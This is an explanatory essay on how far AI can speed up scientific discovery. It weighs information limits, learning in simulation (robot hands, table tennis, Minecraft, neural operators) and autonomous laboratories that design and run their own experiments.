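Information theory makes the difference precise. Let X be the unknown fact, D all the existing data, and A any answer that someone works out from D. Then

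I(X; A) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; A) is the number of bits of information that A carries about X. Nobody's answer can carry more information about the fact than the data do. Yudkowsky argues that for human thinkers the left side is far smaller than the right. Kelly's argument is that for problems such as ageing the right side is itself too small. Both could be correct.

Suppose the right molecule is one of a trillion equally likely candidates, so identifying it takes about 40 bits. If existing data hold only ten bits about which one it is, a perfect thinker can cut the list to about a billion and then has to run a test. Millions of bits about other things would not help. Solomonoff induction has the same limit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that its predictions converge to the correct ones for the sequence it observes. If that sequence consists of star positions,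 the method will learn to predict them very well and might well discover gravity, but it could still be unable to predict whether a new drug damages the liver.

Secret codes are a rare case in which people can calculate whether the evidence is enough. In the simplest kind, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so finding the right one takes about 88 bits of information. In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to calculate how long a message must be to provide that much. Because English is predictable, each letter of the coded text supplies roughly 3.2 bits towards the key, and about 28 letters are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. With ten letters, many keys give different sensible messages, and even an infinitely powerful computer could not determine which one the sender wrote. A text of 300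 letters contains enough information to identify the message, so anyone who can't decode it needs to reason better.

In autumn 2026, AI showed that many old ciphers were of the second kind. Carter Church, an engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a poor scan of a coded letter from 1809, which Napoleon had ordered his stepson to send to one of his generals. The letter has about 1,300 signs, of 155 different kinds. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* (2026), the model searched the web and found a historian's table giving the meanings of 33 of these kinds, which covered about a third of the letter. Nobody had connected the table with this letter before. The model then worked out the rest, and the whole job took six hours.

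This is a good example of what Yudkowsky describes, since the evidence had been sufficient all along. But people had not tried hard and failed. Church said that historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important work. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. But The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that some could stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. So the further premise seems to hold for most of Tomokiyo's list and may fail for the rest.

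*Think Twice* gives older examples of inventions and discoveries that came long after the materials for them existed. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Given these cases, people are probably overlooking important ideas now. But we can't infer from them how many of today's problems could be solved with what we already have, because the examples were drawn only from problems that someone eventually solved.

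The same blog post points out that half the people in one experiment recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. It suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less information than people think. But those people already knew Napoleon's face, so they only had to pick it out from the other faces they remembered. Someone who had never seen him could not have learned what he looked like in any detail from those pixels.

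Yudkowsky's own story also depends on the further premise. He chose a message that shows objects moving under the laws his physicists want to discover, so the answer is in the data. Even then, after years of work, a planet full of geniuses still had two viable theories until the second grid arrived. After the third grid, they had to make a major change to the winning theory. They do no experiments on the senders' world, but they have to wait decades for new observations.

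He acknowledges in passing that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation, but replies that even the tiniest correlation carries some. This is true, though the amount may be very small. A bit that matches the right answer 50.1% of the time carries about three millionths of a bit of information about it. It would take at least 350,000 such bits, all independent, to equal one reliable answer to a yes-or-no question.

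The premise can also hold for one part of a project and fail for another. In the search for rentosertib, existing data were enough to put TNIK at the top of the target list. The chemists learned only from laboratory tests that the liver cleared their first molecules too quickly. A better thinker might have predicted that from other chemists' tests of many similar molecules. It is much less likely that anyone could have predicted from existing data how much lung capacity patients would keep after a year on a drug nobody had taken before.

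## The view that learning in simulation can replace the real world

People who hold this view accept that some skills and discoveries take thousands or millions of trials, but argue that most of those trials can happen inside a computer. In the formula T = W/s + n × d, this would convert waiting time (n × d) into thinking time (W/s). Moderate supporters would keep a few rounds of real-world trials, while the boldest see no reason in principle to keep any.

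### King's argument from chess

In November 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that computer chess had misled people about AI, because chess is far simpler and more predictable than the world. Isaac King, a reader, replied in a comment that the world also follows "a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'". He thought the main difference was that the world offers vastly more possible moves.

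King did not find this difference decisive, because chess is already too big to search completely. An average position has about 35 possible moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 35¹⁰ sequences, or 2.8 quadrillion. Chess programs win by ignoring nearly all of them, and AlphaZero learned which ones to ignore by playing against itself. King added that planning is still possible when some information is hidden, because a planner can assign a probability to each thing it cannot see and choose the action with the best average result.

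Another comment in the same discussion went further and called physical testing "a handy shortcut" for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. The commenter pointed out that engineers do not design skyscrapers by watching a series of prototypes collapse, and asked why, if better planning can cut the number of tests to one, it can't cut it to zero. The example is good, but skyscraper design relies on a long record of earlier tests of steel, concrete and finished buildings, and engineers still often test scale models of tall towers in wind tunnels.

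King's premise has theoretical support. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. But such a simulation could take too long to be useful. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, gives the example of Schrödinger's equation, which governs the behaviour of matter. Solving it exactly for a molecule with about 100 electrons would take current methods longer than the age of the universe. Each electron has three coordinates, so 100 electrons have 300. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, a program that stored one number for every combination would need 10³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

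A simulation needs a starting position as well as rules. A chessboard shows every piece, but no instrument can record where every molecule in a patient is. Practical simulators therefore leave out most of the detail and use approximate rules for the rest. How well simulated practice works depends largely on where those rules come from.

### Self-play with exact rules

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so its games stay challenging as it improves. Its neural network guides a look-ahead search towards promising moves, training teaches the network to copy the search's choices, and the improved network then guides the next search. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network keeps getting better moves to copy.

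A simulator for self-play has to list the legal moves, compute the next position and determine the winner. People invented all of these rules for chess, so a chess simulator has no reality gap. Mathematics and some kinds of software come close. Elsewhere, even deciding what counts as winning can be hard. Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that AlphaZero only had to maximise a simple score, while a self-driving car needs a much more carefully worded goal.

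### Practising in many different simulators

A robot's simulator is never exact, because nobody knows the precise friction of a tabletop or the delay in every motor. A policy is a program that chooses the robot's next movement from its sensor readings. If a policy practises in only one simulator, it may come to depend on details that are wrong. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training in a great many slightly different simulators. The training looks for the policy p that maximises

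E[R(p, ξ)]

where ξ is one random setting of the simulator, covering things such as friction, weight and lighting. R is the score that the policy earns with that setting, and E is the average over all settings. Suppose engineers know only that the friction of an object lies between 0.5 and 1. A policy that trains only at 0.75 may squeeze just hard enough for that value. One that trains over the whole range has to find a grip that works throughout, or learn to adjust when the object starts to slip. The real object is then just one more case.

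In 2019 OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand that then solved a real Rubik's Cube. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee accepts this as a success, with significant caveats, on a task simple enough to simulate. People write the rules of motion and contact in such simulations from known physics, and they use measurements or educated guesses to choose the ranges within which the settings vary at random. This randomisation can't prepare a robot for real-world differences that nobody thought to include.

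*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a neural network trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of picking up objects and opening doors and drawers. A planning program with full knowledge of each simulated scene produced the demonstrations, and the network learned to imitate them from camera images. The program used more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes, with random changes to the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions.

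With no practice on a real arm, the network then controlled one and moved objects as instructed in 95 of 120 trials. π0.5, a leading competing model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 47. Some of that lead came from the network's design. The team also trained a network with the design of an older competing model, π0, on the simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded 46.5% of the time. This was much better than π0 itself but only about seven percentage points better than π0.5.

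Opening doors went less well. A wheeled robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures. The simulator also handles only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, so it excludes cloth, cables and most food. Training on more types of object raised scores in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real arm.

### A table tennis robot

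Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, may have the most impressive physical skill learned in simulation so far. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche et al., 2026) describes how Ace learned to rally entirely in simulation, one shot at a time. Each episode began with a ball flying towards the robot, and the reward depended on whether Ace returned it and on the placement or spin of the return.

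The training used two neural networks. One chose the movements and received only noisy, delayed measurements like those from real cameras. The other scored those movements using the ball's true position and spin. Ace therefore got accurate feedback without learning to rely on information it would not have in a match.

The simulator computed the ball's flight using textbook physics for gravity, air resistance and the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve. The bounce off the racket was harder to describe, so the team fitted part of its formula to data from real games. They also trained a small neural network on game data to correct the remaining errors.

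In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. It also returned balls that had clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. In one case, its movements began to change 49 milliseconds after the ball touched the net. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. They included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles. About half the sessions were internal tests without outside umpires.

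Real matches made much of this improvement possible. The engineers used match data to update the rules for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket. They added professionals' shots to the training, and gave Ace a larger network and stronger motors. Sony AI wrote that Ace has to "progressively play stronger players in the real world" to collect experience of how they play. The software found serves in simulation, but they then had to pass a test on the real robot.

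Ace needed these matches because nobody had a good simulator of a human opponent. Dürr and colleagues explain that without one, Ace could not train directly to win, only to return the ball well. AlphaZero, by contrast, could train on the final result of every chess game.

### Other robots trained in simulation

Smaller projects in 2026 had very mixed results. *SimRetract* (2026) used simulated demonstrations to train a robot to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) and *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) also describe robot arms that learned only in simulation. In *RESET* (2026) and *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent writes the robot's control program, runs it in a simulated copy of the scene and revises it after failures.

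| Project | Task | Real-world result | Failures and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimRetract* | Taking over a retractor | Grasped it in 45 of 50 trials | Kept the wound open in only 39 |
| *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* | A task that involves grasping | 21 of 24 trials | Feasibility study |
| *RESET* | Up to eight tasks on each of four robots | 223 of 280 trials | Humanoid robot managed 13 of 40 |
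| *Agentic RSR* | 18 tasks | Solved 8 tasks | Solved two others only in simulation |
| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* | Several tasks, ten trials each | 35% average success | Failed about two trials in three |

Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. With 21 successes in 24 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

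Small differences between simulated and real scenes can greatly affect how well a robot performs. The retractor robot normally used a mask that marked the instrument in its camera image. Without the mask, its grasping success rate fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. Testing only in simulation would have made the mask seem like a minor improvement.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Real scores on such tasks were low mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock out of place than the simulated one. *ARSTAG* (2026) trained robots on simulated demonstrations for seven real tasks, such as grasping and stacking, but stacking small blocks and inserting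 screws remained difficult.

*RESET* checked its simulator more directly by recreating the object layout of each real trial in simulation and running the same program there. On one robot, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials, but they would have matched in about 88% even if they were unrelated, because the robot succeeded about 91% of the time in reality and 97% in simulation. The results from a second robot are stronger evidence, because it failed more often and chance would produce a match in only about 66% of trials, while the outcomes matched in 90%.

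Simulated training can also outperform real training because simulations are easy to vary. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot had to walk to objects and handle them. In the original setting, training on 100 simulated demonstrations gave similar results to training on 100 real ones. The team then moved the robot's starting point, the table and the objects. After training on 800 simulated demonstrations that covered a wider range of layouts, the robot succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% after training on the 100 real ones. The simulated set was eight times as large, but a computer can produce extra demonstrations without anyone guiding a robot by hand.

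### Worlds learned from recordings

When nobody can write down all the rules, developers can use a learned world model, like Waymo's newest driving simulator. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an AI that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and dig for diamonds. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and did not play the game itself until its final test.

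The training had three stages. The model first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would reach a goal, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised on its own predictions, starting from a recorded scene, choosing actions, predicting what would happen next and learning to prefer actions that led to higher predicted rewards.

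The risk in this last stage is that an action can earn a predicted reward only because the model is wrong. To limit this, the team penalised behaviour that strayed too far from what the AI had learned by imitation. They also trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, because a model trained mostly on successes might predict success too often.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in the actual Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier AI had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. Practice inside the model produced better results than imitation alone, especially for the harder items. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the simulated inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

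An earlier version of Dreamer learned without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play in the actual game, or about 58 days at 20 steps a second. Dreamer 4's recordings amount to about 106 days. The comparison is rough, but it shows that Dreamer 4 still needed a lot of experience of the game, which people supplied.

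Supporters hope that ordinary video can supply most of this experience. When the team gave Dreamer 4 the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions kept at least 85% of the accuracy gained from having all the actions. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game it had seen only in videos without recorded actions. A robot might therefore learn mainly from web videos, plus a small number of recordings that include actions.

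King suggested, more ambitiously, training a large network on the enormous amount of data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. He thought that an AI able to predict physics could also predict people, since people obey physics. But records of particle collisions contain almost no information about what any particular person will do. The network would need other data to predict that, even if it found shortcuts that avoid tracking every particle.

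### Neural operators

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, agrees that slow experiments hold science back. She writes that an AI that only produces more hypotheses gives scientists a bigger haystack to search. In her view, AI can help science most by reducing the need for experiments. She led the team that invented neural operators, a kind of neural network that imitates slow physics programs.

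Many physical laws are partial differential equations, which relate changes in a quantity such as temperature or pressure across space and time. A conventional solver divides space into small cells and computes the changes in each cell step by step. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* explains that the solver has to repeat this work for every new scenario. A neural operator learns from many solved examples to predict the solution to a new scenario directly.

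A metal bar with heaters along it is a simple example. Once the temperatures settle, the temperature u at a point x is

u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the heat supplied at point y, and G(x, y) is how much one unit of heat at y warms the bar at x. Anyone who knows G can find the temperatures for any arrangement of heaters by adding up the contributions, without solving the equation again. A neural operator learns functions like G from examples. When the contributions do not simply add up, it combines several such sums with nonlinear steps between them. Because it learns functions of position rather than values on a fixed grid, it can give answers at a finer spacing than its examples had.

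Training reduces the difference between the network's answers and the solver's. Engineers can also penalize answers that violate the known equation, and can use real measurements to correct the solver's errors. Anandkumar reports that neural operators run 10,000 to a million times faster than conventional solvers in many areas. At 10,000 times faster, an hour's calculation takes about a third of a second. But each solved example may take a lot of computation to produce, so the method is useful mainly when people have many similar questions.

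Neural operators can also help with design, because engineers can calculate how each small change to a shape would affect the result. Anandkumar's best example is a catheter, a tube that doctors insert into the body. Bacteria can swim up it and cause infections. A neural operator simulated the bacteria in the flowing liquid and found an inner shape for the tube that blocked them. The design cut contamination about a hundredfold and needed only one set of physical experiments, instead of the usual series of trials and changes.

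Her weather model, FourCastNet, learned its rules mostly from measurements. It was trained on about 50,000 samples of a record that combines some 40 years of satellite observations with physics. She reports that it is more accurate than conventional forecasting programs and tens of thousands of times faster. She acknowledges that some AI weather models fail to predict storms more extreme than any in their training data, and argues that building more physics into them would help.

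That remedy requires someone to know the physics. Nobody has a usable equation for how a year of treatment with a new drug will affect scarred lungs. The equations are much better known in engineering, but even there, Schnitger (2026) writes in the engineering-simulation magazine *Benchmark*, simulation has not replaced physical tests and probably never will, because it is only as good as the physics behind it.

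### What "no real-world experiments" means

The phrase is literally true of AlphaZero, whose training and final test needed only a computer. For Dreamer 4, it means that the AI did not play the game while learning, although people had already played it for thousands of hours. The *MolmoB0T* network trained without data from real robots, but it was built on a model that had already learned from a large collection of images and text. Ace practiced rallies in simulation, but its engineers needed real matches to improve the simulator. The catheter design relied on what scientists had already learned about fluids and bacteria, and it took one set of experiments to confirm.

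Simulators need real data first, but supporters can fairly reply that many projects can share one simulator. If building it takes k real rounds and each project needs one more for validation, m projects average k/m + 1 rounds each. If k is 40 and 20 projects share the simulator, each needs three rounds on average, compared with twelve in the hypothetical ten-year project. With six-month rounds and thinking 100 times faster, that project would take about a year and a half instead of six years. If only one project uses the simulator, it needs 41 rounds, far more than the twelve it would need without one. Simulation therefore saves the most time where many problems share the same rules, as in weather and fluid flow, and the least where a problem is the first of its kind.

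## The view that AI should run real experiments itself

People who hold this view agree that an AI can learn some facts only by acting on the world. They conclude that the AI should run experiments itself in autonomous laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. In the formula T = W/s + n × d, they expect d to fall because a round no longer has to wait for a person to study the results and set up the next test. They expect n to fall because software can choose tests carefully and run many at once.

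### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the general case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. They argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them. In their view, AI developers have nearly used up the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that data can't contain discoveries nobody has made.

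An AI that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want to change the reward, the score that training tries to raise. A human expert often sets this score by judging the AI's answer before anyone has tried it. If experts score proposed experiments this way, the AI learns to propose experiments that experts like, and it can't discover better ones that they underrate. A "grounded" reward instead measures a real result, such as the strength of a new material. People can still supply grounded feedback, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted instead of judging the recipe.

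Silver and Sutton argue from history that any AI without contact with the real world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An AI trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. In their account, people got past each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world.

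This is a strong argument against learning only from people's opinions, but a weaker one against learning from their measurements, which can contradict what the people who recorded them believed. Johannes Kepler relied largely on another astronomer's tables to work out that planets move in ellipses. But a learner that runs its own experiments can take the one measurement that would distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, even if nobody has recorded it before. It can also find out what causes what. If patients who took a drug recovered more often, perhaps doctors gave it to the healthier ones. A researcher can rule that out by assigning the drug at random.

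Silver and Sutton allow for experience that isn't physical. They count AlphaProof's work with the proof checker as experience, and they suggest that a materials simulator could supply rewards. However, they think programs trained in simulators, such as AlphaZero, never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

They also accept that physical experience takes time. Even if an AI designs a drug, they write, the trials "cannot be completed overnight". Here they agree with Amodei, whose first limit was the speed of the outside world. They list this delay as a possible safety benefit of their approach, because it might slow down an AI that was improving itself. But it would do so only where improvement depends on slow physical tests, and an AI that rewrites its own code can often see the effect by running it.

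### How a closed loop works

In a closed loop, the result of one experiment determines the next without a person deciding. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a system that searches for heat-tolerant enzymes.

SAMPLE's software begins by proposing three enzymes, each with a gene made from a different combination of ready-made DNA pieces. Machines then join the pieces in about an hour, copy the resulting genes in another hour, make the enzymes in three hours, and measure how well they withstand heat in three more. The software uses the results to update a statistical model that predicts the heat tolerance of every enzyme in the collection, including those not yet tested, and chooses the next three from the new predictions. Each cycle takes about nine hours.

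Several automatic checks keep bad data out of the model. For example, the software checks that the machines made DNA and that the enzyme's activity changes plausibly with temperature. If a check fails, the software marks the test as inconclusive and puts the enzyme back in the queue.

Closed loops are older than today's language models. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a machine called Adam was the first to form hypotheses about yeast genes and test them itself. Its designers described the loop in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, described in 2015, used statistics to choose which compounds to test and identified an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

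### Choosing the next test

One way to choose a test is by expected information gain, which is the average amount by which its result would reduce uncertainty about the answer. This suits a scientist who wants to know which theory is true, but an engineer who wants the best enzyme would be wasting tests by learning exactly how bad the poor ones are.

Bayesian optimisation is designed for the engineer's problem. The model makes a prediction for each untested candidate and also estimates how far off that prediction could be. SAMPLE gives each enzyme x the score

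score(x) = P(x) × [m(x) + w(x)]

where m(x) is the predicted heat tolerance, w(x) is the margin of uncertainty, and P(x) is the probability that the enzyme works at all. The software tests the enzymes with the highest scores.

Suppose the model predicts that enzyme A will tolerate 60 °C, give or take 2 degrees, and that enzyme B will tolerate 57 °C, give or take 8. If both are sure to work, A scores 62 and B scores 65. The software tests B, despite its lower prediction, because B might tolerate a higher temperature than A. If B does poorly, the model becomes more certain about B and similar enzymes, and their scores fall. The software therefore tests a wide range of enzymes at first and later concentrates on the most promising kinds.

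P(x) matters because an enzyme that doesn't work gives no information about heat tolerance. If A had a 90% chance of working and B only 50%, A would score 55.8 and B 32.5, so the software would test A. Rapp and colleagues tried this rule and a close variant in 10,000 simulated searches, using published measurements of a different family of enzymes. Both found heat-tolerant enzymes after an average of 26 measurements. Choosing at random, or leaving out P(x), took three to four times as many.

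### One good candidate among 1,000

A simple example shows how much time the choice of tests can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidates works and every test is reliable. The table shows the time needed to find it if a round of testing takes nine hours, as in SAMPLE, or a year, as in a long drug trial.

| Strategy | Rounds | Tests | Nine-hour rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
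| One at a time | About 500 on average | About 500 | 188 days | 500 years |
| Batches of 100 | About 5.5 on average | About 550 | 2 days | 5.5 years |
| Tests that each halve the field | 10 | 10 | Under 4 days | 10 years |
| All at once | 1 | 1,000 | 9 hours | 1 year |

Someone who tests candidates one at a time will on average get about halfway through the list before finding the right one. Halving takes ten rounds, as it did with the 1,000 blood samples. Testing everything at once is quickest but uses 100 times as many tests as halving.

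Neither shortcut is always available. Halving requires a single test that can check 500 candidates together, for instance by mixing them, and a patient can't take 500 drugs at once. Testing everything at once requires enough material and equipment for 1,000 tests, which is practical when each test is a drop of liquid on a plastic plate. But 1,000 trials the size of rentosertib's Phase III trial would require 320,000 patients with the same lung disease.

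Most real searches fall in between, because testing one candidate gives some information about similar ones. SAMPLE had 1,352 enzymes to choose from. Testing them all, three at a time, would have taken 451 rounds, but the team stopped after 20. A 2021 project listed in the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* also used Bayesian optimisation, to improve a laboratory test of enzyme activity, and needed to try only 7% of the possible combinations.

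The best batch size depends on whether rounds or tests are scarcer. In simulations by Rapp and colleagues, small batches made slightly better use of each test because the model could learn from one result before choosing the next test. But small batches require more rounds. When each round is slow and each test is cheap, a laboratory does better to run large batches and accept some wasted tests, as the GPT-5 project did with its first batch of 7,502 mixtures.

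### Better enzymes and recipes

Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of SAMPLE's software, each starting with the same six natural enzymes. After examining less than 2% of the collection, all four had found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than any of the six could. One copy found such enzymes by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds. The difference came from small random errors in measuring the first six enzymes, which led the copies to choose different tests from the first round. Chance can therefore change the length of a single search by ten rounds.

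*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reports a similar success by Zhang and colleagues, whose laboratory improved an enzyme used for reading DNA. After three rounds, the best version made 37% fewer reading errors than a commercial enzyme. The share of successful candidates rose from about 60% in the first round to 70% in the third, which suggests the software was learning from its results.

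The GPT-5 protein project tested far more candidates, but its gains had several causes. According to GPT-5's notes on the first batch, repeated tests of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. Staff then changed some ingredients, and typical variation fell to 17%. After the third batch, they improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the best earlier recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round. Smith and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so nobody can tell how much of the 40% saving came from the closed loop itself.

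Some of the good ideas were clearly GPT-5's. Before it had seen the earlier recipe, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that had made that recipe successful. Only two of its 480 plate designs had basic flaws, one of which was a unit conversion error that left only two sugars in every well. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University developed the earlier recipe, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The recipe may need more work for other uses, though. The team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it produced detectable amounts of nine.

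AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does more of the planning. In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe six AI agents that divide up the work of searching the literature, checking which chemicals are in stock, planning the procedure, writing code for the machines, running it and suggesting improvements.

The team asked AutoDNA to improve a method that builds DNA one letter at a time. It tried a different washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The success rate for each letter rose from 93% to 98%. Because the losses multiply with each letter, this raises the share of eight-letter strands that come out complete from 56% (0.93⁸) to 85% (0.98⁸). AutoDNA then tried a shorter reaction time, which lowered the yield slightly, and stopped. The final method was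 about as good as the best that human chemists had published.

AutoDNA also saved time by combining procedures that it would otherwise have run one after another. In one case this cut the work from 1,435 minutes to 399, although none of the chemical reactions went any faster.

In its longest test, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back. The test took 162.9 hours and 9,365 machine steps on 25 instruments. *Nature* published a later version of the work in November 2026. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the system in that version carried out 11,382 operations and recovered the data without errors. These results are good evidence that software can manage a week of delicate laboratory work, but not that it can make discoveries, because scientists already knew how to store data in DNA.

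### Testing new hypotheses about yeast

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that came closer to ordinary scientific research. The researchers gave it about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast. One program searched these for patterns, and another linked the patterns to measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, most commonly that raising the level of some amino acid would make yeast more or less resistant to a harmful substance. A language model then designed experiments to test them, and robots grew the yeast.

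The system tested only eight of the 1,933 hypotheses, plus a ninth that it formed later from its own results. In three of the nine, the yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction. For example, the amino acid arginine made caffeine more harmful to the cells. In three others it changed in the opposite direction, and in the remaining three the result was unclear. Each experiment included a control, usually a second amino acid that the hypothesis did not involve. In five of the nine, the control showed that the effect was not specific to the substance being tested.

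The system wrongly predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid; the yeast grew better than expected. A program then searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances associated with better growth. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, it partly protected yeast from formic acid, which nobody had shown before. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the first experiment's data, so this is a small but real example of a closed loop producing a discovery.

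The system could also avoid experiments by using past results, all of which it stored in a database. When it proposed that the amino acid proline would lower resistance to formic acid, the database already contained the relevant result. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, and it had not lowered resistance.

Such a system can produce hypotheses much more easily than it can test them. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that it will have to select hypotheses strictly to get as much information as possible from each run. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across medicine. In mathematics, software can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Examples of a complete loop are still "often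 anecdotal".

### The work that people still do

None of these laboratories ran without people, and the remaining work went well beyond refilling bottles.

| System | What the machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | Chose, made and tested enzymes for 20 rounds | Designed the DNA pieces and the heat test, and re-measured the best enzymes |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks | Designed and tested 29,527 mixtures | Wrote the instrument programs, prepared and loaded ingredients, and improved the process between rounds |
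| AutoDNA | Planned and ran experiments on more than 20 instruments | Replaced supplies and maintained the machines |
| Chalmers | Formed hypotheses, designed experiments, grew yeast and analysed the results | Prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed safety |

Some of this work is easy to automate in principle. With a better layout or another arm, a robot could move the Chalmers plates. Inventing a new measurement is harder to automate. Rapp and colleagues call this the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for other purposes, because their machines could only read tests that produce a colour or a glow.

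People also chose every goal. Ross King, the Chalmers study's senior author, told The Brighter Side of News (*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*) that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and judging the broader meaning of the results.

Human work between rounds can also make later rounds faster. The last three rounds of the GPT-5 project took two months in total, which leaves about four months for the first three.

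### When machines misread the results

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials for batteries and other uses. Robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) recounts that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper was eventually corrected.

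X-rays scattered off a powder produce a pattern of peaks, and software looks for the arrangement of atoms that best explains it. Two materials with similar arrangements can produce almost the same pattern, so the best match may be wrong. A laboratory can therefore make a known substance quickly and reliably but record it as a discovery. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times faster than a human researcher, but people still have to verify what it finds.

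In a closed loop, a misreading also affects which test comes next. This happened twice to SAMPLE, when its checks failed and the software recorded a heat tolerance for an enzyme that did not work. Rapp and colleagues deliberately left both errors in the data. The two affected copies of SAMPLE still found heat-tolerant enzymes, because later measurements outweighed the false ones. Later measurements can correct occasional errors like these, but if an instrument misreads every sample of a certain kind in the same way, further rounds will only make the model more confident in the mistake.

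The best protection is to measure the result in a different way. When Rapp and colleagues made SAMPLE's four best enzymes in living bacteria and tested them by hand, all four tolerated more heat than the best natural enzyme, the top two by nearly 10 °C. But the gains were smaller than the machines had measured.

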